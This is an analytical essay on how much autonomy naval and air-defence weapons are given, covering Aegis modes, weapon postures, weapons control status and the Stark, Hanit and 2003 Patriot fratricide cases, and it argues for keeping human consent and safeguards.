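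Probably no one deliberately chose how ready the ship was that evening. The captain believed that it was in readiness "Condition III Yellow", but the officer in charge of the combat information centre and the weapons control officer both believed that it was in "Condition III White". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the weapons control officer had not initialised his console for that reason. A commander who thinks he has set a default may find in an emergency that his crew has been following another one.

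A higher setting might not have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the Stark before the first hit, but that judgement covers all the ship's weapons and sensors. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks the gun might have stopped both missiles if it had been in automatic and the ship had turned side-on to the attacker. The missiles came from about 30 degrees left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's firing arc, and the ship held its course from when its radar detected the aircraft until the second missile hit.

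The gun had also failed tests intermittently, which investigators later traced to a badly connected wire. Brindel afterwards blamed the equipment, writing in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* that the radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", but the Navy's findings contradict him. Automatic mode would probably have improved the ship's chances, though it could not have turned the ship.

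Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship. Nobody knows whether he would have attacked otherwise, but the crew had greatly improved the ship's readiness without letting any weapon fire automatically.

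On 14 July 2006, Hezbollah hit the second ship, the Israeli missile ship INS Hanit, off the Lebanese coast with an Iranian C-802 anti-ship missile, killing four sailors. Within a week, Globes (2006), an Israeli business newspaper, reported on the navy's first inquiry. The inquiry found no negligence, and found that the missile ships had their systems in stand-by because military intelligence had not warned of anti-ship missiles. The Hanit's sensors detected the missile, but the operators had only 20 seconds to identify it.

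A later, harsher investigation under Brigadier General Nir Maor found that an officer had switched off some of the ship's defences about an hour before the attack without telling the commander, according to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. The Jerusalem Post identifies the main one as Barak, a system of interceptor missiles, though the Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, citing Defense News, says the officer put defences in stand-by. That morning another officer had suggested that Hezbollah might have the kind of missile used in the attack, but senior officers on board dismissed this as "imaginary and groundless". The navy later removed the officer who had deactivated Barak from his post and barred him from serving on ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*.

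Israeli officials disagreed about whether Barak would have helped. The Jerusalem Post describes Barak as capable of intercepting the missile and reports the panel's view that the crew should have thwarted the attack. The navy's commander, David Ben-Bashat, replied that the ship would have been hit anyway, because two other ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an operator would have consented in time, but it is weaker against automatic mode, which does not depend on an operator recognising the missile. However, if the missile really looked like a returning jet on radar, a system set to fire automatically might also have shot down the jets.

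Neither case shows how semi-automatic mode would have performed, because both ships had set important defences lower than that. The cases are strong evidence against leaving a weapon unready, but only weak evidence that it should fire without consent. They are also a selected sample, since nobody investigates the patrols on which a cautious setting prevented a wrongful shot. The U.S. Naval Institute counted 330 similar Iraqi missions in the nine months before the attack on the Stark, so a Mirage flying near an American ship was very rarely about to attack it. Firing automatically at such aircraft by default would have been reckless. A better default for the Stark would have been a crewed console and a gun that tracked objects and sounded alarms, with automatic fire available only against objects that moved like missiles.

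### The gap between default and maximum

Buyers sometimes ask for a default setting well below a weapon's maximum, which is the most autonomy it can technically use. The South Korean company DoDAAM makes the Super aEgis II, a turret with a heavy machine gun that can find and track people by itself. The company told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that all its customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. With the safeguards, an operator had to enter a password to unlock the turret and give a separate command to fire. The turret can reportedly still work fully autonomously, so the customers seem to have lowered the default without lowering the maximum.

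The British Brimstone missile changed in a similar way. Its early version could only search for targets by itself, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided option that lets a person pick the target. The missile kept its autonomous mode.

In Ukraine, by contrast, jamming creates pressure for more autonomy because it can cut a drone's link to its human operator. Even so, a strike with one small piloted drone typically involves three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack, according to CSIS. It describes software that recognises targets or helps with navigation as routine there. In its 2026 paper, CSIS is inconsistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U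 comes closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements may use different standards for full autonomy, and neither establishes how often a V2U attacks a target that no person has approved.

Manufacturers' claims leave the same gap. The German company Helsing, which announced in 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 strike drones for Ukraine, advertises that the drone can find a target again and attack it without a data connection. It also says that a human stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Both can be true if the human approves the target before the link fails, but a buyer would need to know how long that approval lasts and what the drone does if it finds two similar vehicles. The developers of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian anti-drone turret presented in 2025, say that it needs almost no human involvement once in place and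 that a prototype has shot down Shahed-type drones. This describes what the turret can do, but not who, if anyone, approved each shot. To confirm that independently, an investigator would need a record of the weapon's mode when it fired, and armies at war seldom publish such records.

A wide gap between the default and maximum autonomy settings lets a commander increase autonomy during a raid, but it has drawbacks that are easy to overlook in peacetime. Crews get little practice in a mode they seldom use, and engineers collect less data on how it behaves. Crews then switch to the setting they know least during the heaviest attacks. Reviewers also have to decide whether to classify the weapon by its default or its maximum setting.

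### How strong is a software default?

A default setting protects against accidents and forgetfulness, but it does little to restrain an operator who has decided to change it, because changing a software setting takes seconds. For a ship's gun, fast switching is partly the purpose, since a crew that needs ten minutes to leave semi-automatic mode might not be able to use another mode in time.

On the Hanit, one officer lowered the ship's defences, and the captain did not know for an hour. A system that lets one person lower a setting unnoticed may also let one person raise it unnoticed. Software can prevent this by requiring a second person for certain changes, announcing each change to the captain and recording who made it. Changing the setting can still take only seconds, so speed alone does not make the safeguard weak.

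Software updates are a larger worry than operators because a programmer can change the default on every drone that receives the next version, rather than on one weapon at a time. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, so a mistaken or malicious update could change the default across much of a force before anyone in the field noticed.

A hardware lock avoids that problem by putting a physical break in the firing circuit, such as a switch that needs a metal key. No software fault or remote intruder can close the circuit, but somebody has to be present to do it. This suits a destroyer, which has a crew aboard, but an uncrewed boat's setting has to be fixed before it leaves port. The lock also causes delay. If a sailor needs half a minute to fetch the key, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 9 kilometres in that time.

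Headquarters can also control a mode remotely with an authorisation key, a code needed to switch the weapon into that mode. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. For a drone, the code could expire after a day or work only inside a certain area. But it has to arrive before the enemy jams the link, so commanders will want to hand out codes in advance, and once every unit holds the code, headquarters no longer controls the mode. The Super aEgis II's password has the same limitation. It keeps out strangers, but if the whole shift knows it, the person who wants to fire can also unlock the gun.

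Leaving out automatic fire is the strongest safeguard, and the best one where the case for including it is weak, as it is for a patrol boat with no one aboard. But the navy then can't use it in a raid, and the function could still be added later. The Royal Air Force had to modify its Brimstone missiles to let a person choose the target, but a drone that already tracks targets by itself may need only new software to choose them without a person.

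A drone with no automatic mode can still fire without human consent, because it receives consent as a message. If command software sends that message on its own, the drone will fire as it would for a commander. A designer who wants to guarantee that a person consented therefore has to protect the command system too, for example by requiring a physical token that only the commander carries.

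## Raising and lowering autonomy in stages

A crew that expects an attack may want its weapons to do more by themselves than the default setting allows, and will want the default back afterwards. In the US Navy's Aegis system, a well-documented example, crews can raise and lower the automation, and can raise it for missiles while leaving it low for everything else.

### The four modes of Aegis

A central computer called Command and Decision governs the ship's radar and weapons. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes four settings for firing at a track:

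| Mode | What the computer does | What a human must do before the weapon fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Work through the whole engagement and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Calculates part of the shot | Complete the engagement and fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets its criteria | Nothing, but a human can stop it |

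Despite its name, Auto SM holds fire until a human acts, so only Auto-Special is an automatic mode in the sense used so far.

A crew moves up from manual by activating "doctrine", the navy's word for a set of if-then rules. Each doctrine statement specifies which tracks it covers and how the computer should respond to them. *Fire Control Systems*, apparently a Navy training text, also describes automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. In an invented example, the computer might engage a track in Auto-Special if it is within 20 kilometres, is flying towards the ship below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second, and does not answer as a friend. A second statement, active at the same time, might put aircraft under Auto SM, so the ship may be in more than one mode at once.

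The officers and senior sailors who run Aegis start writing these statements months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different rules from one bound for the western Pacific, because its crew expects Iranian missiles rather than Chinese ones. Crews also group the statements into packages. A non-saturation package is for periods when the watch has time to assess each contact, and a saturation package is for raids that would overwhelm the watch. The radar can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage, told Scharre that a watch has only ten or twelve people and that a crew can activate a tested package within seconds.

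Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates this power in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the fight during a watch. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months in the Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as it was written, tested and ready.

### A key beneath the software

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a hardware lock that applies in all four modes. No voltage can reach the weapons unless somebody inserts a key and turns it from red to green. The crew can leave the key in the switch at red, which saves the half-minute it would take to fetch it.

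The switch also lets a crew rehearse safely. On arriving in a new region, the crew activates its doctrine with the weapons disabled and watches whether any local traffic would trigger them. This can reveal a rule that would make the weapons fire at a regular ferry or a scheduled flight, but not one that would make them fire only at an aircraft that was absent during the rehearsal.

Galluch had a team demonstrate each mode for Scharre in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched a few seconds after the tactical action officer turned the key to green, and he turned it back to red as soon as they had launched. In a final run, the crew let Auto-Special fire and then destroyed the missile in flight by pushing a button.

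In the demonstration, Semi-Auto alone saved more than half of the manual time, so a crew can get most of the possible time savings without giving up consent. The way the officer used the key also made Auto-Special work much like a very fast semi-automatic mode, since nothing could fire until he acted. But the team faced only one simulated track at a time. In a raid from several directions, he would probably have to leave the key at green and could then only object.

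Scharre thinks more automation might have prevented the Vincennes disaster. The cruiser's crew was fighting Iranian boats when an airliner and an Iranian F-14 fighter took off from the same airport in quick succession, and the crew confused their tracks. The airliner was on its normal route and transmitting its identity, so a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at it. This is plausible, but it depends on the doctrine's inputs. If a rule relied on an identity that the crew had entered wrongly, the computer would have made the same mistake faster. The argument is stronger for using the computer as an additional check, so that a shot needs both a human's consent and a track that the rules do not exclude.

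### Postures for the hardware

The navy has also used a slower set of stages, which govern how much physical work a crew must do before the ship can fire. Undated Navy training slides, which cite a tactical note apparently from 1994, call these stages weapon postures. In *Weapon Posture 3*, the most restrictive, the captain held the firing devices, the ammunition was locked away, and moving to a less restrictive posture could take several hours. In *Weapon Posture 2*, meant for routine steaming on deployment, authorised sailors held the devices and moving up could take several minutes. In *Weapon Posture 1*, the devices were in place and the captain could allow automatic tracking and engagement, but operators still had to take some action before anything could fire. The slides also recommend a "tactical" setting above Weapon Posture 1 for heightened readiness.

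The fleet adopted the postures in response to a 1992 accident, when the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly fired missiles that hit a Turkish destroyer during an exercise. According to *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, the fleet still had more than 15 major weapons accidents or incidents after it adopted them. Physical barriers therefore did not end the problem, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were before, or how many happened on ships that were following the rules.

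The system also gave a group commander a standard way to put every ship into a known state. The commander could order different postures for different types of threat. One slide, *Battle Group Operations*, gives an example from the Fifth Fleet, which set Posture 1 for air and surface warfare and Posture 2 for anti-submarine warfare.

### Hold, tight and free

Modes and postures determine what a weapon can do, while weapons control status tells air-defence crews which aircraft they may shoot. The status has three levels, which Army Study Guide, a website for American soldiers, reproduces from an Army training task. Under weapons hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at any aircraft they have not positively identified as friendly.

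The step from tight to free lets a crew fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, rather than only at those identified as hostile. Suppose a crew has identified 85 of the 100 aircraft on its radar as friendly and 3 as hostile. Under tight it may fire only at those 3, but under free it may also fire at the 12 unidentified aircraft, including any airliner whose transponder has failed. An automatic weapon under tight could therefore be safer than a semi-automatic one under free, if tired operators consent to most of what the computer recommends. This depends on sound identification, because the crew may fire at an aircraft wrongly labelled hostile at either level.

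Even the lowest level permits some firing. The U.S. Air Force regards self-defence as inherent in all weapon control procedures, and separate instructions normally settle whether this includes defending others. A human crew can ask what those instructions mean, but for a gun in automatic mode, somebody has to decide before a "hold" order whether the gun should stop firing altogether, defend only its own ship or also defend a tanker alongside.

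Different people often control the status and the mode. Under *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, Army officers command the air-defence units, but an area air defence commander, usually from another service, controls their fire and issues the rules of engagement. Plans and orders can set the weapons control status. A crew might thus receive "free" by radio while its console is still in an automatic mode chosen when the status was "tight". Each setting may have been reasonable when chosen, but perhaps nobody would have approved the combination.

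### Why the change has to start early

How early a crew must start raising autonomy depends on how much time it has once a missile appears. In an invented example, a ship's radar first detects a missile at 25 kilometres, and the ship must intercept it at least 2 kilometres away. An interceptor averaging 500 metres per second needs 4 seconds to cover those 2 kilometres, and the radar and software need another 10 seconds to form a track and identify the missile. Real figures vary with the weapon.

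| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Time until the missile is 2 km away | 77 s | 26 s |
| Less 4 s for the interceptor's flight | 73 s | 22 s |
| Less 10 s for tracking and identification | 63 s | 12 s |

The faster missile travels at three times the speed of the slower one but leaves the crew less than a fifth as much time to decide, because the fixed delays take the same number of seconds out of a shorter total time. If a manual engagement takes 40 seconds and a Semi-Auto one takes 18, both modes are fast enough against the slower missile but too slow against the faster one. This comparison is rough because some of those seconds may overlap with tracking.

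The crew has less time to decide if it wants to check whether the first interceptor has hit, which takes 3 seconds, and still have time to fire another. Against the slower missile, the crew must launch the first interceptor within about 61 seconds of detection, which leaves 51 seconds to decide. Against the faster missile, it would have to launch within 2 seconds, before the computer has formed a track, so it must either fire two interceptors together or rely on one.

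Detection range matters as much as speed. If clutter or low flight hides the faster missile until it is 15 kilometres away, the time to decide shrinks from 12 seconds to less than half a second. No operator can decide that quickly, and a crew still in manual mode no longer has time to switch modes.

If a ship needs five minutes to move up from Posture 2, a missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 270 kilometres in that time, and one flying at 300 metres per second covers 90. The ship's own radar cannot detect a missile skimming the waves at either distance, because the curve of the earth hides it. The crew therefore has to start raising the posture in response to a warning or a pattern of events, before it can detect a missile. Aegis crews shorten the last step by writing and testing the rules in advance, but the captain still has to decide to use them.

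### When to wait for a person

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, which they call adjustable autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe have worked on when a machine should transfer control to a person, which depends on how much better the person's decision is likely to be and how much harm the delay would do.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that software classifies a track correctly 90 per cent of the time and an operator 98 per cent of the time, and that each second of waiting lowers the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Waiting for the operator is worthwhile if the answer comes within 8 seconds. An operator who takes 5 seconds per track can answer in time for the first track in a queue but not for the second, because that answer comes after 10 seconds. The best setting can therefore change as the queue grows, even if the software and the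 operator perform as well as before.

The example's main weakness is that it counts every error equally. As with the self-defence threshold, a possible airliner justifies more delay than a missile-like track far from any air route, so a weapon should be able to treat two objects on the same screen differently.

In Dutch naval experiments, de Greef and Arciszewski varied automation by object and by the operator's workload. Varying it by object resembles a doctrine statement, since the captain can decide in advance which kinds of track a human must judge. Workload is a more awkward basis for automating a weapon, because the computer would take over when the operator is busiest and least able to notice the change or check the result, and an enemy can add to the workload by sending more objects. It would be safer to let a heavy workload increase the automation of routine jobs, such as labelling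 aircraft on known routes, and leave the permission to fire as the captain set it. The operator would then have more time for the difficult tracks.

### What should set off the change, and who should order it

A general warning is the earliest trigger for raising autonomy. The Army's three air defence warnings are white when attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is "imminent or in progress". A crew that raises autonomy at yellow gains time, but may leave the weapon in a dangerous setting for many days without an attack. If the crew waits for red, missiles may already be on their way. A trigger based on a particular track is more selective, but it comes late, as the time budget shows.

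Crews can also use the number of incoming threats to decide when to switch to automatic mode. If several missiles arrive together at 300 metres per second, a team that deals with one at a time has the 63 seconds shown in the table. That is enough for one engagement if each takes 40 seconds, or three if each takes 18. Galluch judged that manual control works well against one or two threats. A crew can calculate its threshold from its own engagement times before sailing, so it does not have to guess under fire. But an enemy who knows or suspects the threshold can send cheap decoys to push the crew into automatic mode while friendly aircraft are nearby.

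On Aegis ships, the authority to raise the level of autonomy rests with the captain. This puts an experienced officer in charge of the rules and makes it clear whose order counts, but it fails if the captain is asleep, injured or cut off. Written delegation covers those cases, so the Navy's slide on *Battle Orders* includes the question of how much latitude captains mean to give the tactical action officer to release weapons.

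When an air battle intensifies, the Army manual allows commanders to delegate the authority to engage aircraft much further down, to the leaders of Avenger teams, which operate vehicle-mounted short-range missiles. These teams can then respond without waiting for a headquarters that may be overloaded or out of contact. However, this gives junior leaders with a partial view of the airspace the most freedom when the situation is most confused. If their weapons are also moving to a more automatic mode, headquarters has loosened two controls at once, which a sensible plan would avoid unless the unit had practised the combination.

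### Step size and confirmation

Some weapons offer very few steps. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* describes an older version of the Phalanx gun as having only two modes against air threats, automatic and manual. Two modes are easy to tell apart, but the crew has to go from very little automation to a great deal in one step.

Finer steps let a crew use only the speed it needs, but they also multiply the combinations of settings. Four modes applied separately to five kinds of threat give 1,024 combinations, far more than a crew could rehearse. Packages solve much of this problem, since a ship might test three combinations thoroughly and use no others. Galluch's crews tested how statements overlapped, because two rules that are harmless alone can have an unwanted effect together. Testing also has to continue. The naval writer Filipoff observes in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent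 software updates can require regular retraining, and that scripted exercises can mask a decline in technical competence.

Another intermediate step is to automate only nonlethal defences. The Ship Self-Defense System, which links sensors and weapons on some American ships, can recommend an engagement to the operator. In automatic mode, according to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it can fire weapons, transmit jamming signals, launch chaff or a decoy, or combine these. A designer could automate jamming and decoys first and still require human consent for missiles and guns. A false alarm would then waste a decoy or give away the ship's position, but it would be unlikely to kill anyone. Some missiles will get past the decoys, so a crew under heavy attack may still need to automate missiles and guns.

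Everyone involved has to know when the level of autonomy has been raised or lowered. In Galluch's simulator the sailors reported each action aloud, which lets a colleague catch a wrong order. Speech is less reliable when the room is noisy and people are frightened, and terms such as "Auto SM" are easy to misunderstand. An order about launchers preceded one of the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. A display can't be misheard and stays visible, but it may show the setting somebody requested rather than the one in force. The light on the Fire Inhibit Switch is better in this respect because it shows the position of the key itself.

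Neither method shows the operator what the new setting will do. Before a package takes effect, the console could highlight every track the weapon would engage under it. An operator who saw an airliner highlighted would have a much clearer reason to stop than any mode name could give. But the preview takes time, and a crew would have to skip it in a sudden raid.

### Coming back down

A raised setting should have a time limit based on the warning that prompted it. If intelligence indicates a danger until dawn, the setting should lapse at dawn unless the captain renews it for a new reason. A fixed 30-minute limit is too short for some threats and too long for others, and it may expire in the middle of an attack.

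The number of engagements can also serve as a limit. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre argues that the damage a failing weapon can do depends partly on how long a human takes to correct the failure. If a faulty system starts a new engagement every 6 seconds and its operator takes 20 seconds to understand the problem and stop it, the system will have started four wrongful engagements. If it returned to semi-automatic mode after two, it would start no more without the operator's consent. The same limit would be disastrous against ten real missiles, so a crew would have to raise it for a saturation attack and accept the greater risk from a malfunction.

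Autonomy can also be lowered in one part of the sky and not in another. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically draws a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator must still approve every engagement. As Scharre notes, at least 30 countries have similar defensive systems that can fire without such approval, and a moving no-fire sector would be especially valuable in those. The sector protects only aircraft the system recognises as friendly, and a missile approaching behind one may get through.

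Losing its communications link can also change an uncrewed weapon's autonomy, and Scharre distinguishes three defaults for when this happens. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that humans have already approved and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets as well. Scharre thinks "fail-dangerous" might be justified, but Arkin's case for restraint supports "fail-safe" for an uncrewed patrol boat among civilian traffic.

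Crews can use such functions only if designers have provided them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American AI-policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. Aegis partly contradicts this, since its crews rewrite the rules for every deployment, but they can do so because engineers built in adjustable rules, an abort button and a key.

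Many people expect settings to rise more easily than they fall. A threat gives the crew a clear reason to raise the setting, while lowering it requires somebody to declare the threat over. An officer will face an inquiry for lowering the setting an hour before an attack, but probably not for leaving it high for an extra week unless the weapon hits something innocent.

The documentary evidence for this upward bias is thin. The Navy's slide on *Transition Between Weapon Postures* reports that no captain's immediate superior had ever overruled a decision to raise readiness in a threatening environment. Another slide, *Weapon Postures & ROE*, makes captains responsible for raising readiness to protect the ship while keeping their superiors informed. The slides suggest that raising readiness was easy, but they do not establish that captains were slow to lower it, and perhaps no captain had raised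 it without good cause. Other evidence points the opposite way. Galluch's officer turned the key back to red after every shot, and the Stark and the Hanit both had important defences set too low when missiles hit them. The case for an upward bias therefore rests mostly on argument, and it applies better to a long crisis than to ordinary patrols. Navies could use their own logs to test it by comparing how long crews take to raise readiness after a warning with how long they take to lower it after the warning is withdrawn.

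Some reluctance to step down is also rational. Suppose a captain learns that there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack in the next ten hours, with every hour equally likely. At the start, the chance of an attack in the coming hour is 2 per cent. After five quiet hours, the chance that an attack is coming at all has fallen to about 11 per cent, but it would have to come in the remaining five hours, so the risk in the next hour is about 2.2 per cent. After nine quiet hours it is 2.4 per cent. Quiet alone is no reason to lower the setting until the ten hours are up, when this reason for keeping it high suddenly disappears. Few real warnings have such a clear end, so a cautious captain can keep extending them.

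## Patriot in 2003 and the limits of a supervising operator

The US Army's Patriot is the best-documented example of a raised autonomy setting that became routine. Crews first used its automatic mode in combat in 1991, against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and by the 2003 invasion of Iraq the Army relied on it. In the first two weeks of the invasion, Patriot units with operators at their consoles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

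### How automatic mode became normal

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch the tracks. Each battalion has a command centre that coordinates its batteries. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and an operator can abort an interceptor in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, which the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. Once people had given Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where commanders would have accepted enormous risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning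 bombers, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be Patriot's normal mode, but Hawley's early studies suggested that the software was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, unable to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies, so only written guidance kept the default well below the maximum level of autonomy.

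Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very confident in the system after the war.

There were reasons for doubt even then. Critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and one Scud that a battery failed to intercept hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, which made tracking less precise the longer the system ran. Choosing a different engagement mode would not have corrected the timing error.

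Hawley warned against automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army then shortened training and put less experienced soldiers on its crews. His history partly vindicates his own advice, which is a good reason to compare it with other accounts. But he does not oppose automation itself. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) credit automatic mode with successful interceptions in both Gulf wars and argue that modern air defence is too complex to manage without automated support.

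### A minute, or ten seconds, to decide about the Tornado

The first shoot-down happened over Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, appeared on the screen and seemed to be heading straight at them. The object was a Tornado descending towards its base. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query and got no answer. The rules of engagement allowed a battery to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

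The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors, several of which are settings or procedures that people had chosen long before. Programmers had based the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a bomber coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, reflecting the threat from Iraq.

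Other safeguards had failed too. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry uses "autonomous" to describe this lack of a direct link with headquarters, not automatic fire.

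Hawley treats both shoot-downs as consequences of relying on automatic mode. The British summary does not specify which engagement mode Patriot was in when it shot down the Tornado, but it states that the crew launched the missile. If the crew did launch it, a rule requiring human consent would not have saved the aircraft, because they consented.

The accounts also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British figure is about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. In a minute, the crew could have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, but in 10 seconds it could do little except accept or reject the label on the screen. According to the British inquiry, the software would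 probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues instead that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss by themselves, though other systems might have prevented it. That argument blames automation too much, since the British inquiry found that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. But both official investigations also concluded that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, so a crew acting as the Army had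 trained it could still kill two allies.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado, commanders improvised a safeguard that left the weapon in automatic mode. Hawley's history gives the following sequence for the second shoot-down, on 2 April:

1. Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The control system could still select a target, but nothing could fire, so commanders expected to get a second look before any engagement.
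2. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar.
3. The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the battalion's command centre, ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The system already had a target that met its criteria, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
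5. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type that destroys its target by hitting it and searches with its own seeker in the final approach. There was no missile to find, but it found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. His order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The improvised safeguard made the mistake easy, because taking a launcher off standby now removed the last barrier to a shot as well as making the launcher available, which is all it normally does.

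US Central Command gave a different account. Its summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), stated that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each report increased confidence in the others, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this account, the officer meant to fire. The problem was a false belief shared by several people, and the officer would probably have given explicit consent if the system had required it.

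*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television station's investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's account of an unintended launch. According to Riggs's sources, an order to bring the launchers up set off an automated launch. The operators could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone had checked. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had little chance of reconstructing the event accurately. Hawley's writings differ on whether the system misclassified the F/A-18 or tracked something that was not there. The surviving evidence favours an unintended launch but does not prove it.

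Central Command's summary and Riggs's sources agree that the same supposed missile appeared at several stations. This was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed, because Riggs describes a fault that was affecting many of the radars. Before the war, a Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. At a command post in Kuwait, Riggs's team watched a contractor run in shouting "Don't shoot!" as soldiers studied an apparent missile. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

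### How bad was the record?

US Patriot units engaged targets 11 times in the 2003 campaign. Nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were fratricides, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces. The Army Research Laboratory calls this 18 per cent fratricide rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005) counts a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

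The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the two shoot-downs amount to roughly one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board used this comparison to explain why even very rare failures could kill someone, since about 60 Patriot units, American and allied, may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. It also judged eight of the nine missile interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and no attacking missile caused coalition damage or casualties. Both figures are fair, but the 18 per cent concerns how far to trust a decision to fire, and the one in 20,000 concerns the danger to a pilot on a single flight.

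Both can be true because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose the software had mistaken one sortie in every 500 for a missile. It would have raised 82 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, so only about 10 per cent of its alarms would have been correct. For even half its alarms to be correct, it could have mistaken no more than about one sortie in 4,600. The software would have needed that accuracy before anyone could sensibly let it fire on every alarm with so many friendly aircraft flying.

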